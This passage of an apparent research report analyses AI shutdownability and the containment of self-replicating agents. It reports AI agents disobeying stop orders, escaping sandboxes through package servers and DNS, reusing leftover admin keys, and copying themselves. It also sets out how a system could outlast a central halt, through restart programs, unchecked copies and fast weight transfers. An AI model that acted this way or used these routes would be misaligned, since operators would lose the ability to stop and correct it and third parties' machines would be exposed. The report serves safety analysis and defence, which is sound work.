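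"Corrigibility" (2015) argues that adding penalties for bad behaviour does not look promising, because an agent with a reason to deceive people would search for forms of deception that the penalty's definition had missed. Telling the agent to stay stoppable above all else could also fail, because it might use enormous resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. The paper reports no known design that met all its requirements.

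### Preferences between outcomes of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) starts from the idea that an agent can care a great deal about what it achieves in a run of a given length while having no preference between runs of different lengths. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each.

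Thornley's example is a misaligned agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. Resisting shutdown leaves it with one fewer paperclip now but makes it much more likely to run for a second period.

| | Allows shutdown | Resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that shutdown comes early | 90% | 10% |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

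An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and resists shutdown. A Thornley-style agent ignores the chance of early shutdown and compares only runs of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether the run is short or long, so it allows shutdown even though its goal is still bad.

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between long and short runs would rarely resist shutdown, rather than resisting half the time. Outside simple games, an agent never gets to choose outright how long it runs, because each action leaves some chance of early shutdown and some chance of late shutdown. Thornley proves that, given some further assumptions about competent agents, such an agent never sacrifices anything to make one length more likely than another. He calls this property neutrality. Resisting shutdown nearly always requires some sacrifice, if only of time or computing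 power, so a neutral agent nearly always lets it happen.

A neutral agent might still block shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can either earn its user $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it is still running later, it will earn another $100 either way. An agent that maximised the user's money would work honestly, but a neutral agent steals because stealing brings in a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people could at least shut this agent down and retrain it. That is an advantage if people can repair the harm, but it would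 not help if the reckless act itself were catastrophic.

Neutrality also doesn't fully prevent managing the news. An agent that will not resist shutdown itself may still gain by building a robot beforehand that resists for it if things turn out well. Thornley expects such schemes to take enough resources to deter agents in practice. But a software agent could write another program instead of building a robot, and that might take very few resources.

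### How training produces neutrality

To train neutrality, researchers put an agent through the same small task many times and reduce its reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. It earns the most reward by choosing a length at random and then performing as well as possible.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the reward for a coin worth c points as

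λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current attempt, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. They set λ to 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one in all of its first four attempts. On the fifth, a long run earns 81% of the usual reward and a short one earns 123%.

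In one of the mazes, the agent is shut down after two moves unless it steps on a button that delays shutdown by one move. It can reach a coin worth 2 points without the delay, but needs the extra move to reach a coin worth 4. Ideally, the agent presses the button half the time and takes the most valuable coin it can reach in each case.

The first experiment, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), used very simple agents. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on hundreds of mazes and tested them on new ones. On a scale where 1 means an even split between two run lengths, the agents scored 0.75 with one training algorithm and 0.77 with the other. A score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79% of the time. The agents also collected a larger share of the coins available in each run than conventionally trained agents did, by 11% and 18%. Cullen and colleagues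 suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training mazes.

A later account of this work on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on 2,048 written prompts, each offering a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. They then tested the models on a new kind of prompt, in which the model could choose to make a longer run more likely. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score at every run length, as in the paperclip example.

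| | Qwen, before and after training | Llama, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing a long run | 99.5% → 48.7% | 78.9% → 50.2% |
| Average chance of paying to influence shutdown | 62% → 30% | 42% → 23% |
| Prompts where paying was the most likely answer | 59% → 1% | 53% → 0% |

The training therefore carried over to a kind of choice it had not included. But a fully neutral model would never accept a loss to influence shutdown, and these models still gave that choice a probability of 23% to 30%. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every possible run length. This mistake is a cautious one, but it shows that a model can pass the main test without having learned the intended rule. Both models were choosing among written options rather than working as agents with tools, so they had nothing to break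 into and no way to copy themselves.

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful, a loss he calls a "safety tax". In the maze above, an ordinary agent always takes the 4-point coin, while a neutral one averages 3. If the distant coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. They acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

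The tax may be smaller outside mazes. Thornley shows that neutral agents can still make long-term investments, such as giving up $1 today for $3 tomorrow, because they can weigh what they gain if they run for a long time against what they lose if they are shut down early. Armstrong's agents would make such an investment even if they were almost certain to be shut down before it produced a return. But a neutral agent won't use any resources purely to keep itself running, even when its user would want it to. If a scheduled shutdown were about to ruin a week-long experiment, the agent might not take a minute to ask for a postponement.

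### What "length" means once there are copies

A neutral agent can have a good reason other than survival to copy itself. Suppose a job would take one agent ten hours, and setting up a second copy takes six minutes. After five hours, the agent would have done half the job alone, or 98% of it with the copy's help. A neutral agent compares how much it would get done with and without copying itself, and copying gets more done unless shutdown comes within the first 12 minutes.

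Thornley accepts that agents might create helpers for this reason. In a reply on the LessWrong page for *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers conceded that the same-length rule alone doesn't guarantee that agents won't do this. The researcher argued that exact copies would inherit the original's neutrality, while making an equally capable copy that wasn't neutral would probably require separate training. A neutral agent also wouldn't put extra effort into hiding its helpers, so people would probably notice them.

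This defence works best when the helper has the same weights. But an agent can get a capable helper without training one, by downloading an open-weight model that nobody trained to be neutral. Some agents in the Palisade tests installed another developer's model this way, though they were instructed to. Even a copy that would accept an order to stop has to receive one, so if an agent has placed helpers on forty rented machines, its operators need to know about all forty to stop them.

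Thornley measures length up to the moment the agent receives a particular shutdown signal. A neutral robot can therefore take care crossing the road, because being hit by a car would not count as shutdown. But a neutral agent could also make a backup in case its server crashes. If its goal extends beyond its own shutdown, it might even have reason to make a copy that carries on with the job afterwards. Its neutrality would not count against this, because making the copy would not affect when the original receives its signal.

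Designers could instead count a run as lasting until the last copy stops. A copy made only to outlast a shutdown would then lengthen the run, and a neutral agent would not spend resources on making one. But copying itself to work faster would still be worthwhile. Training would also become harder. Part of the method's appeal is that trainers can easily see how long a run lasted, but they would now have to track every copy.

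Preventing unwanted copying therefore needs a separate rule, which can't be simple because copying is sometimes part of an agent's job, as it was in the Kubernetes tests by Zhang and colleagues. An agent would have to learn which copies its operator wants. Thornley's proposal tries to avoid relying on complicated human preferences like this one.

### Tasks that end, and systems that only answer

A simpler approach is to give the agent a goal that expires. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal by David Dalrymple for time-bounded utility functions, under which an agent prefers to shut down after a set period. An agent that cares only about this week has no use for a copy that would run next week. However, a deadline can make copying more attractive. If a job needs 100 hours of work and is due in 24, one agent can't finish it but five can. The agent therefore also needs a limit on how many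 machines it can use.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down, which it would achieve by doing useful work. If it escaped its developers' control and reached its own off-switch, it would press the switch instead of harming anyone, and the developers would learn that it had become able to escape. The main objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that the AI would have an incentive to frighten people into switching it off, as their agent did when its bonus for being shut down was too large. Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it seems.

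Another approach relies on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an agent could take a request to stop as evidence that stopping serves its goal. Thorstad finds this natural, and compares it to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Soares and colleagues had already described a case where uncertainty isn't enough. An AI with the goal of maximising people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and want to find out. But if people tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them, it would still resist, because it is mistaken about what counts as success.

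In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and his colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" instead of an agent. It would develop theories to explain data and answer questions about them, giving probabilities rather than taking actions. Such a system would have no assignment that shutdown could interrupt. They also suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

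Somebody could turn a system that only answers questions, such as the Scientist AI, into an agent by connecting it to a program that repeatedly queries it for the command most likely to achieve a goal and runs that command. The combined system would pursue the goal even though the model has no goals of its own. The developer can prevent this while it controls access to the model, but not after the weights are public.

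Microsoft accepts that it will build agents and wants rules to govern them. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, published by THE Journal in September 2026, describes a draft code for the company's own models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to pass a test by breaking rules they had acknowledged.

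The draft was not yet guiding training when Microsoft published it, and the company plans to use a revised version from 2027. So far it describes the behaviour Microsoft wants, with no evidence that its models will behave that way. Thornley would also train models to be averse to resisting shutdown, but thinks this might not work. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, or a model may learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards. Developers also can't yet look inside a model to check what it has learned, and a capable model might start working against its training partway through. Thornley proposes neutrality as a further safeguard in case the others fail.

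### Pressure towards persistence

Companies have commercial reasons to train the opposite tendency. A customer who assigns a month of work wants an agent that retries after errors, restarts crashed programs and finds another way when one is blocked. OpenAI had trained the research model in the July attack to be highly persistent. A model can in principle learn to persist through software errors but still obey an order to stop. However, a shutdown notice in the middle of a job can look much like any other interruption. If developers reward an agent for overcoming a wider range of obstacles, they have to train it more carefully to treat shutdown as an exception.

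Thorstad doubts that shutdown is as hard a problem as its theorists claim, at least when people make an urgent request and give good reasons. He argues that models generalise sensibly from experience, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one. In the same way, a model that has learned to stop when asked in many ordinary jobs may well stop in a new one. This seems to fit how current models behave when instructions are clear, but it gives less assurance about agents that work unsupervised for weeks and may receive a request that is brief or second-hand.

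Open weights make the problem harder. The researchers made their two language models nearly neutral between long and short runs through inexpensive fine-tuning, with a single pass over 2,048 prompts. Anyone who downloaded such a model could presumably train the neutrality out again at a similar cost. They might not need to, since a passive model may still spread when told to, and selection would favour any released copies that lost their passivity. Designing a model to accept shutdown therefore offers protection mainly while the model stays with a developer who wants to keep that property.

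### Which threats go away

A system that really accepted shutdown and did not try to spread would be easier to contain. Its operators would not have to worry that it would hide its intentions until it was strong enough to resist, plant backups to survive shutdown, or try to talk them out of shutting it down. If they discovered a problem, they could end it by stopping every instance they knew of, except for any access or programs left behind. They could then retrain the model and try again. Thornley considers this one of the main benefits, because developers would have to get only the acceptance of shutdown right on the first attempt and could correct the model's other goals later.

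The other dangers of a single system remain, including fatal mistakes and misuse by criminals. If nobody had limited its use of machines, it could also make helpers to speed up its work. Accepting shutdown also doesn't make people give the order sooner. In July, people gave the order only after the attack was over.

A system that stops for anyone who asks is easy to sabotage. If an agent is guarding a company's network, an intruder could tell it to shut down. The agent therefore has to recognise who is entitled to stop it, which could give it a reason to doubt a genuine order.

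### How far a developer could check

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted an order to stop into records of agents at work and asked seven models what they would do next. The models could ask the harness to check a digital signature, which confirmed whether the order came from the trusted operator. The team ran 63,000 tests, covering the seven models, 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, six wordings of the order and ten positions for it.

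Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on fixing software bugs, 1.4% of those based on real developers' conversations, and 3.6% of those from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Every model failed at least once across the three sets. Biyani and colleagues also ran Terminal-Bench tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a false stop order in a file or database result that the agent read while working. The table's last column counts wrongful stops, so lower is better there too.

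| Model | Disobeyed, signature check available | Disobeyed, no check | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

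When models had no way to check whether an order was real, those that obeyed real orders most reliably tended to obey false ones too. Fable 5 never disobeyed on these tasks when it could check, but disobeyed almost a quarter of the time when it couldn't. Whether a model accepts shutdown therefore depends partly on the harness, and a developer who has tested a model in one harness can't assume the same result in another.

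In the tests based on developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the harness had checked the order and confirmed that it was genuine. Some of these were closer to clerical errors, in which a model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. In other cases, models put the task first. When a warning about its budget included an order to stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A developer who watched only for open refusals would miss many failures, because in the bug-fixing and Terminal-Bench tests most disobedient models simply issued their next command.

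Even a perfect score would not be conclusive. Fable 5's 3,000 responses on Terminal-Bench come from 50 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests would be. A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to identify a test as a test when it was built from real conversations, which makes real conversations a better starting point for developers.

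None of these tests measured copying. To measure it, a developer would have to give an agent jobs that extra copies would speed up, vary whether the instructions allow copying, and monitor the machines as well as read the agent's account of its work. One such job would not be enough, because the Claude models that Zhang and colleagues tested showed restraint in one scenario but not in the other.

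## How does containment differ between the two kinds of system?

To contain a system that runs only on its operator's machines, the operator has to keep it within its limits and be able to stop it. Once copies are spreading on other people's machines, defenders have to slow the copying (lower b), remove copies sooner (raise d) or leave fewer machines for copies to use (reduce K). Many measures that work well against a single system do none of these.

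### Network isolation

Guan and colleagues built a worm to break into computers and had to contain it in their laboratory. They had seen it rewrite its own code after failed attacks, so they assumed it could also change any safeguard inside the machines it ran on, and they put all four of their barriers outside those machines. The first blocked all outgoing traffic unless a rule allowed it. The second was a local store of software packages that replaced the internet. The third closed every remaining way out of the servers, including DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites. The fourth was a cryptographic check that prevented anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the laboratory.

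OpenAI's agents got out through two of the routes that the Toronto team had closed. In July they used a shared package server, and in September an agent used DNS. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the September agent was working on a training task that involved searching for information, and it used the training environment's DNS service to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. An agent with no drive to persist or spread can therefore still break out of isolation because something outside would help with its task.

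OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, each job runs in a sandbox with limited permissions, inside a virtual machine that separates it from the host computer. Another boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, it stops the job and alerts the security team.

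OpenAI set its strongest models to attack these barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and passed messages between tasks that should have been separate. These tests let OpenAI close the routes its agents find, but they can't prove that no others exist. The company had already learned from the July attack that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

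Isolation also ends when people start to use the model. Once OpenAI's staff begin working with a new model, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and source code, and parts of its infrastructure. The company then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

Isolation is probably enough for an indifferent system if its task needs nothing from outside. A resource-seeking system is harder to isolate, because anything valuable outside is a reason to look for a gap. Isolation has no effect on copies that have already escaped, but it still affects how often new ones escape. In the earlier example, one copy escaped every day and each lasted two days. Including the further copies they made, about four were loose at any time. If isolation stopped half of those escapes, the number would fall to about two.

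### Protected weights and narrow permissions

A model can't set up a full copy of itself elsewhere without getting its weights out. Weight files are large, so a developer can make this much harder by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold them. Anthropic said it had introduced such limits when it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. A connection of one gigabit a second can carry the 119 gigabytes that some of the Palisade agents moved in about 16 minutes. If the developer capped all outgoing data at one megabit a second, the same transfer would take 11 days, long enough for somebody to notice. The cap has to apply to all routes combined, since an agent could otherwise split the file between them.

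For an indifferent system, a limit on outgoing data guards against theft by people rather than escape by the system. Thieves who obtained the weights could run the model in any harness and order it to spread. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including physical break-ins and recruiting insiders. The limit blocks only some of these. Once a copy has been stolen or has escaped, protecting the original file does not restrain that copy or any made from it.

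Narrow permissions are useful against every kind of single system because they apply whatever the system's reason for acting. If the hospital's computers reject any order above a safe maximum dose, they block an overdose whether the ordering system has made a mistake or is following a criminal's instructions. When OpenAI replayed some of its internal deployments, one model explored other running machines under its user's account and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. After the July attack, OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force even when nobody needs them.

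An escaped copy loses its operator's permissions but gains those of every account it takes over. The owners of other machines can therefore slow its spread by giving their accounts less access. This requires action by thousands of organisations, whereas a single operator could have restricted the system's access before the escape.

### A central halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the jobs using models across the company's research computers and can stop their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This works because an agent can't choose its next action until the model replies. Monitoring software sends Control Room the identifying number of any job that should stop. When that job next requests a reply, the server checks its permission and refuses. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to a temporary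 store of permissions, which takes time to update.

Two features make Control Room harder to bypass. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program. It also fails closed. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it is working again, so an agent that disabled it would stop itself. According to 凤凰网, the system covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models, while the company's public services have separate shutdown arrangements.

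An off switch of this kind is enough to stop an indifferent system on known machines. The system has made no preparations to continue, so nothing restarts it, and the operator needs only a complete list of instances and someone to give the order. The list can be hard to complete, as it was for OpenAI in July. But if no instance is hiding, the only harm from a slow search is the lost time and whatever damage the remaining instances do meanwhile.

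Ordering a halt can take far longer than carrying it out. In the DNS incident of 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The job stopped 2.5 hours after the review began, a delay more than 250 times as long as Control Room's maximum. A month earlier, OpenAI had adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity behind its most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule covered the September alert, the response was much too slow.

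A system that anticipates the switch can use this time. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, it could send about 4 gigabytes in 35 seconds, but in 2.5 hours it could send all 119 gigabytes nine times. It could also prepare before anyone became suspicious, for example by leaving an ordinary program that restarts the agent the next day, or by starting a copy of the model on a server that doesn't check permissions with Control Room. Stopping the original job would not stop the program or the copy. A file transfer already under way could continue too, because copying a file doesn't require further replies from the model.

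After switching off such a system, its operator therefore has to search for accounts, programs and copies it left behind before restarting anything, and block outgoing connections during the search. This applies even to resource-seeking systems with no drive to survive. In July, OpenAI agents regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind, apparently to help with their tests.

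### Time to repair the barriers

OpenAI has also stopped work on a much larger scale. In August 2026, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. After the DNS incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers.

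These pauses were useful because the models were on machines that OpenAI controlled and did nothing while the engineers worked. Copies on other people's machines would keep spreading. In the earlier example with slow removal, the population doubles every 5.3 days, so it would grow about fourfold in 11 days. The extra safeguards also require ongoing computing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model use it covers.

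### Patching and segmentation

After an escape, defenders can reduce the number of machines that copies can use. They don't necessarily have to protect every machine. If copies take over new machines in proportion to the number that remain usable, protecting a share p of them lowers the copying rate from b to b(1 − p). The population stops growing once this is no higher than the removal rate, which happens when p reaches

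1 − d/b.

Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to work out how many people need a vaccine. The table gives the share of usable machines that defenders would have to protect from a slow replicator and from a fast one.

| Average life of a copy | Population doubles every 3 days without removal | Population doubles every hour without removal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 86% | 99.8% |
| 10 days | 57% | 99.4% |
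| 5 days | 13% | 98.8% |

Moderately quick removal and incomplete patching can together contain the slow replicator. Defenders would have to protect almost every machine to contain the fast one, unless they could also remove copies within an hour or two.

Patching is usually slow. At 1.5% of machines a day, about the pace after Code Red's main outbreak in July 2001, protecting 57% of machines would take more than five weeks. The Toronto worm reached half of its network in about five days, and no single patch would have stopped it. Guan and colleagues suggest that organisations use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses before a worm finds them. They also want software that can test patches automatically, because administrators often delay a patch for fear that it will break something.

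Segmentation divides a network so that machines in one part can't freely connect to those in another. The Toronto network had no such divisions, which its designers describe as a worst case. If they had split its 33 machines into three sealed groups of 11, a worm that started in one group could have taken over at most those 11. Real networks need some connections between groups. A worm could use them, but it would find fewer targets, and administrators would have fewer routes to watch.

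"Zero trust" goes further by requiring proof of identity for every access request, even one from inside the network. This makes it harder to use one captured machine to enter the next. The Toronto team also recommends removing unnecessary software, since each program on a machine may contain a flaw.

These measures protect against a single system as well as a worm. Stricter divisions might have slowed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but patches would not have kept them out, because they got in with login details that users had left exposed online.

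### Revoking access

Operators deal with exposed login details by revoking them. For a single system, they do this as part of the clean-up after halting it, and the number of accounts is usually manageable. OpenAI, for example, removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created.

A spreading population is much harder to contain because copies can pool the passwords they steal, as the Toronto worm's copies did. If an administrator changes a stolen password on one infected machine but it still works on five others, copies can enter those and may get back into the first. Defenders therefore have to change all the exposed passwords at about the same time. If they succeed, they slow the copying and prevent some reinfections.

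Revoking a stolen cloud account may stop every copy of a self-replicating AI running on that account. A population with one copy on each of a hundred accounts is less exposed to this, but it has to steal or open those accounts first.

### Finding the copies

Defenders can't remove copies they haven't found. An administrator could look for the large transfers and GPU use that copying a model involves, for a newly started program that runs models, or for scans of nearby machines. The Toronto worm left other signs, including new login keys on machines it had taken over and connections through unusual network ports.

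None of these signs is reliable, since ordinary AI work produces some of them too. An administrator who watches for transfers between internal machines may also miss a copy that comes from a public site. In some of the Palisade tests, the agent worked out that the model it had been told to copy was on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there instead. Air and colleagues had not suggested this to the agent, and saw it most often with Claude Opus 4.6. Guan and colleagues warn that their worm left signs because they chose not to teach it to hide. With administrator access, a future worm could delete logs or imitate normal traffic.

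Detection speed matters as much as accuracy. If organisations take a median of ten days to notice an intruder, and a copy takes an hour to set up, one copy could make more than 200 others before anyone notices it, provided it can find suitable targets. Software that immediately disconnects a suspicious machine would help far more than a better monthly review. It would also sometimes disconnect a legitimate AI server, so defenders have to decide how many false alarms to accept, and they could reasonably accept more during an outbreak.

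An operator already knows where a single indifferent system is running, so they do not need to search for it. Detection is more useful when a system takes resources without the operator's knowledge. For example, ROME's cryptocurrency mining was discovered only because a firewall flagged its traffic.

### Checks by companies that rent out computers

Copies that rent computers need to pass any checks the provider runs on new customers. A stricter provider might ask for proof of identity, confirm that the payment card belongs to the customer, and require a human contact for large GPU orders. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers, mainly to prevent cyberattacks.

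Such checks reduce the supply of machines. They also raise the removal rate, because a provider that knows which customer rents each server can shut down all of that customer's servers at once. For a single system in a rented data centre, the provider's power to cut off a customer is a second way to shut the system down, which could be important if the operator is careless or unwilling to act.

Account checks by banks and job websites can also make it harder for a population of AI copies to survive on rented computers. In the earlier estimate, a new copy earns nothing for a week while it opens accounts and finds work. With an average life of ten days and a rent of $1 an hour, each working copy then had to earn about $2.41 an hour to keep the population steady. If slower approvals extended the period without earnings to two weeks, the figure would rise to about $6.68.

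Identity checks by computing providers work better against self-replicating AI that rents computing power than against self-replicating AI that steals it. A worm that breaks into a server never goes through a check, and an agent using a real customer's account relies on the checks that customer already passed, at least until the customer sees the bill. Copies that rent can also avoid the checks if only some providers require them.

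### What happened to two botnets

Police and technology companies have removed malicious software from large numbers of computers before. For example, Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. German investigators began working on it in August 2018. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its servers in an operation coordinated by Europol, the European Union's police agency. In April, the police used those servers to send infected computers an update that deleted Emotet.

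By mid-November 2021, Emotet was back. Another botnet, TrickBot, had begun installing a new version of it on computers TrickBot already controlled. The takedown had taken almost two and a half years to prepare, and its effect lasted about ten months. It disrupted a major criminal business, but it left behind people who knew how to rebuild Emotet and another network that could spread it.

The Conficker worm shows how long removal can take even when nobody is trying to rebuild the botnet. It began spreading in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Defenders cut off its creators by taking control of the web addresses that infected machines contacted for orders. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. National centres that helped people clean their computers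 had no visible effect, and infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced old computers running Windows XP.

The remaining Conficker machines did little harm because they had nobody to give them orders. A copy of an AI agent that carries its own model and instructions doesn't need orders, so defenders could not disarm it by seizing a central server, or use that server to tell every copy to delete itself. Copies of the Toronto worm on machines without GPUs depended on copies that had them, so shutting down GPU machines could leave many copies unable to act. But the worm redirected its requests to any GPU machines that remained, and its surviving copies could reinfect machines that defenders had cleaned.

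A coordinated takedown would therefore have to reach many machines in many countries quickly, and close the routes by which copies could return. A replicator that doubles every few days would not give investigators two and a half years to prepare. They would need to agree in advance on who could order a shutdown, what evidence a cloud company would need, and how to share the signs of infection. Without such agreements, a takedown might raise the removal rate for only a week.

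### Extreme measures

If ordinary takedowns failed, governments might consider measures that affect everyone. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three such measures and found none promising.

| Measure | How it would work | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions high above the Earth would damage power grids and electronics | Enormous harm to people, with no assurance of disabling the AI |
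| Global internet shutdown | Governments and network companies would stop traffic between networks | Very hard to carry out on a network designed without a central point of control, and very costly |
| Specialised AI | Other AI systems would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power | Untested, and a system strong enough to work might get out of control too |

The pulse would disable machines, including those that run hospitals and water systems. Copies of the AI in protected buildings might survive, and another nuclear power might mistake the explosions for an attack.

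An internet shutdown would bring the copying rate between networks close to zero, but it wouldn't remove any copies. If administrators kept removing copies at the earlier rate, so that each lasted ten days on average, a week without the internet would halve the population. It would recover about five days after the connections returned, unless defenders had used the week to patch machines, which is harder without the internet.

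Specialised AI is the only one of the three measures that would directly raise the removal rate. The least dangerous version would probably be a program that stays on each owner's machines and removes intruders there, much like current antivirus software. A defender that copied itself onto other people's machines might be faster, but governments would then have two replicators to control. None of these measures would make sense against an indifferent system on known machines, because its operator could turn it off.

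### When the developer or the data centre is no longer in control

Open weights remove most of the safeguards that depend on a developer. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's permission limits, monitoring or central halt, and can train away its refusals. Air and colleagues found that refusals were erratic even without such training. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs in the first round, none in the second and 78% in the third. Guan and colleagues call controls by AI companies "structurally irrelevant" to a worm like theirs, because it uses a model that no company can switch off.

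A site that hosts models can remove a file that an AI worm is downloading, and other companies can block copies of the worm that use stolen accounts to reach better models. But neither step would stop a copy that already has its weights, so defenders would have to rely on measures on the machines it tries to spread to, such as patches and detection. The most effective time to address an open-weight model's ability to replicate is therefore before its release, when the developer still has the only copy.

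Smaller models weaken measures aimed at data centres. According to Air and colleagues, models as small as Qwen3.6-27B fit on a high-end gaming graphics card. Customer checks at data centres don't cover home computers, whose owners are unlikely to be watching for unusual traffic. If replicators could also run on television boxes, even more machines would be available to them.

These machines are slow, however, and anything that runs on them will be less capable than the best models. Slower copying gives defenders more time, and the maker of a popular device might be able to patch millions of units with one update. Many cheap devices never receive updates, though, so their owners might have to disconnect or replace them.

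### What governments had prepared by late 2026

Laws and plans for such an emergency were at an early stage in 2026. Forkast, a news site, reported in August that a Kill Switch Act was before the US Congress. Whatever its details, a law requiring developers to be able to switch off their models could only cover models on machines they control. To shut down copies elsewhere, a government would need powers over cloud companies and network operators, and cooperation from other countries.

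California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the authorities. Fifteen days may be reasonable for a system that the developer has already stopped. But in that time, an escaped copy that doubled every 5.3 days would become about seven copies, and a faster replicator could fill every machine it could use. The law counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report copies that were spreading without hurting anyone.

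OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an October 2026 proposal, calls on governments to require security from everyone involved, including developers, companies that run models for others, and the organisations and people who use them. It also proposes giving defenders public money and advanced AI before attackers obtain the same abilities. Better security among ordinary users would leave a replicator fewer machines to spread to, even if its model had open weights. But these measures are mostly preparation, and somebody would still have to coordinate removing the copies after an escape.

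### The measures compared

The table shows how effective each containment measure would be against a system that stays on its operator's machines and against copies that have spread beyond them.

| Measure | Single and indifferent | Single and resource-seeking | Spreading copies | Effect on the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Usually enough if the task needs nothing outside | Helps, but the system may look for gaps | Prevents only further escapes | Fewer new lines of copies |
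| Protected weights | Guard against thieves | Keep it from taking its own model elsewhere | No use after an escape, or for open weights | Fewer new lines of copies |
| Narrow permissions | Limit mistakes and misuse | Limit what it can take | Help only where other owners have set them | Lower copying rate |
| Central halt | Enough, if someone orders it in time | Works, but staff must search for what it left behind | Stops only copies on the operator's machines | Little |
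| Patching and segmentation | Rarely needed | Slow its break-ins | Among the best defences, if widespread | Lower copying rate and fewer machines |
| Revoking credentials | Rarely needed | Ends access it has gained | Works best if all exposed credentials change together | Lower copying rate and, for cloud accounts, higher removal rate |
| Detecting transfers and processor use | Rarely needed, because its location is known | Can reveal diverted resources | Essential, but the signs resemble ordinary AI work | Higher removal rate |
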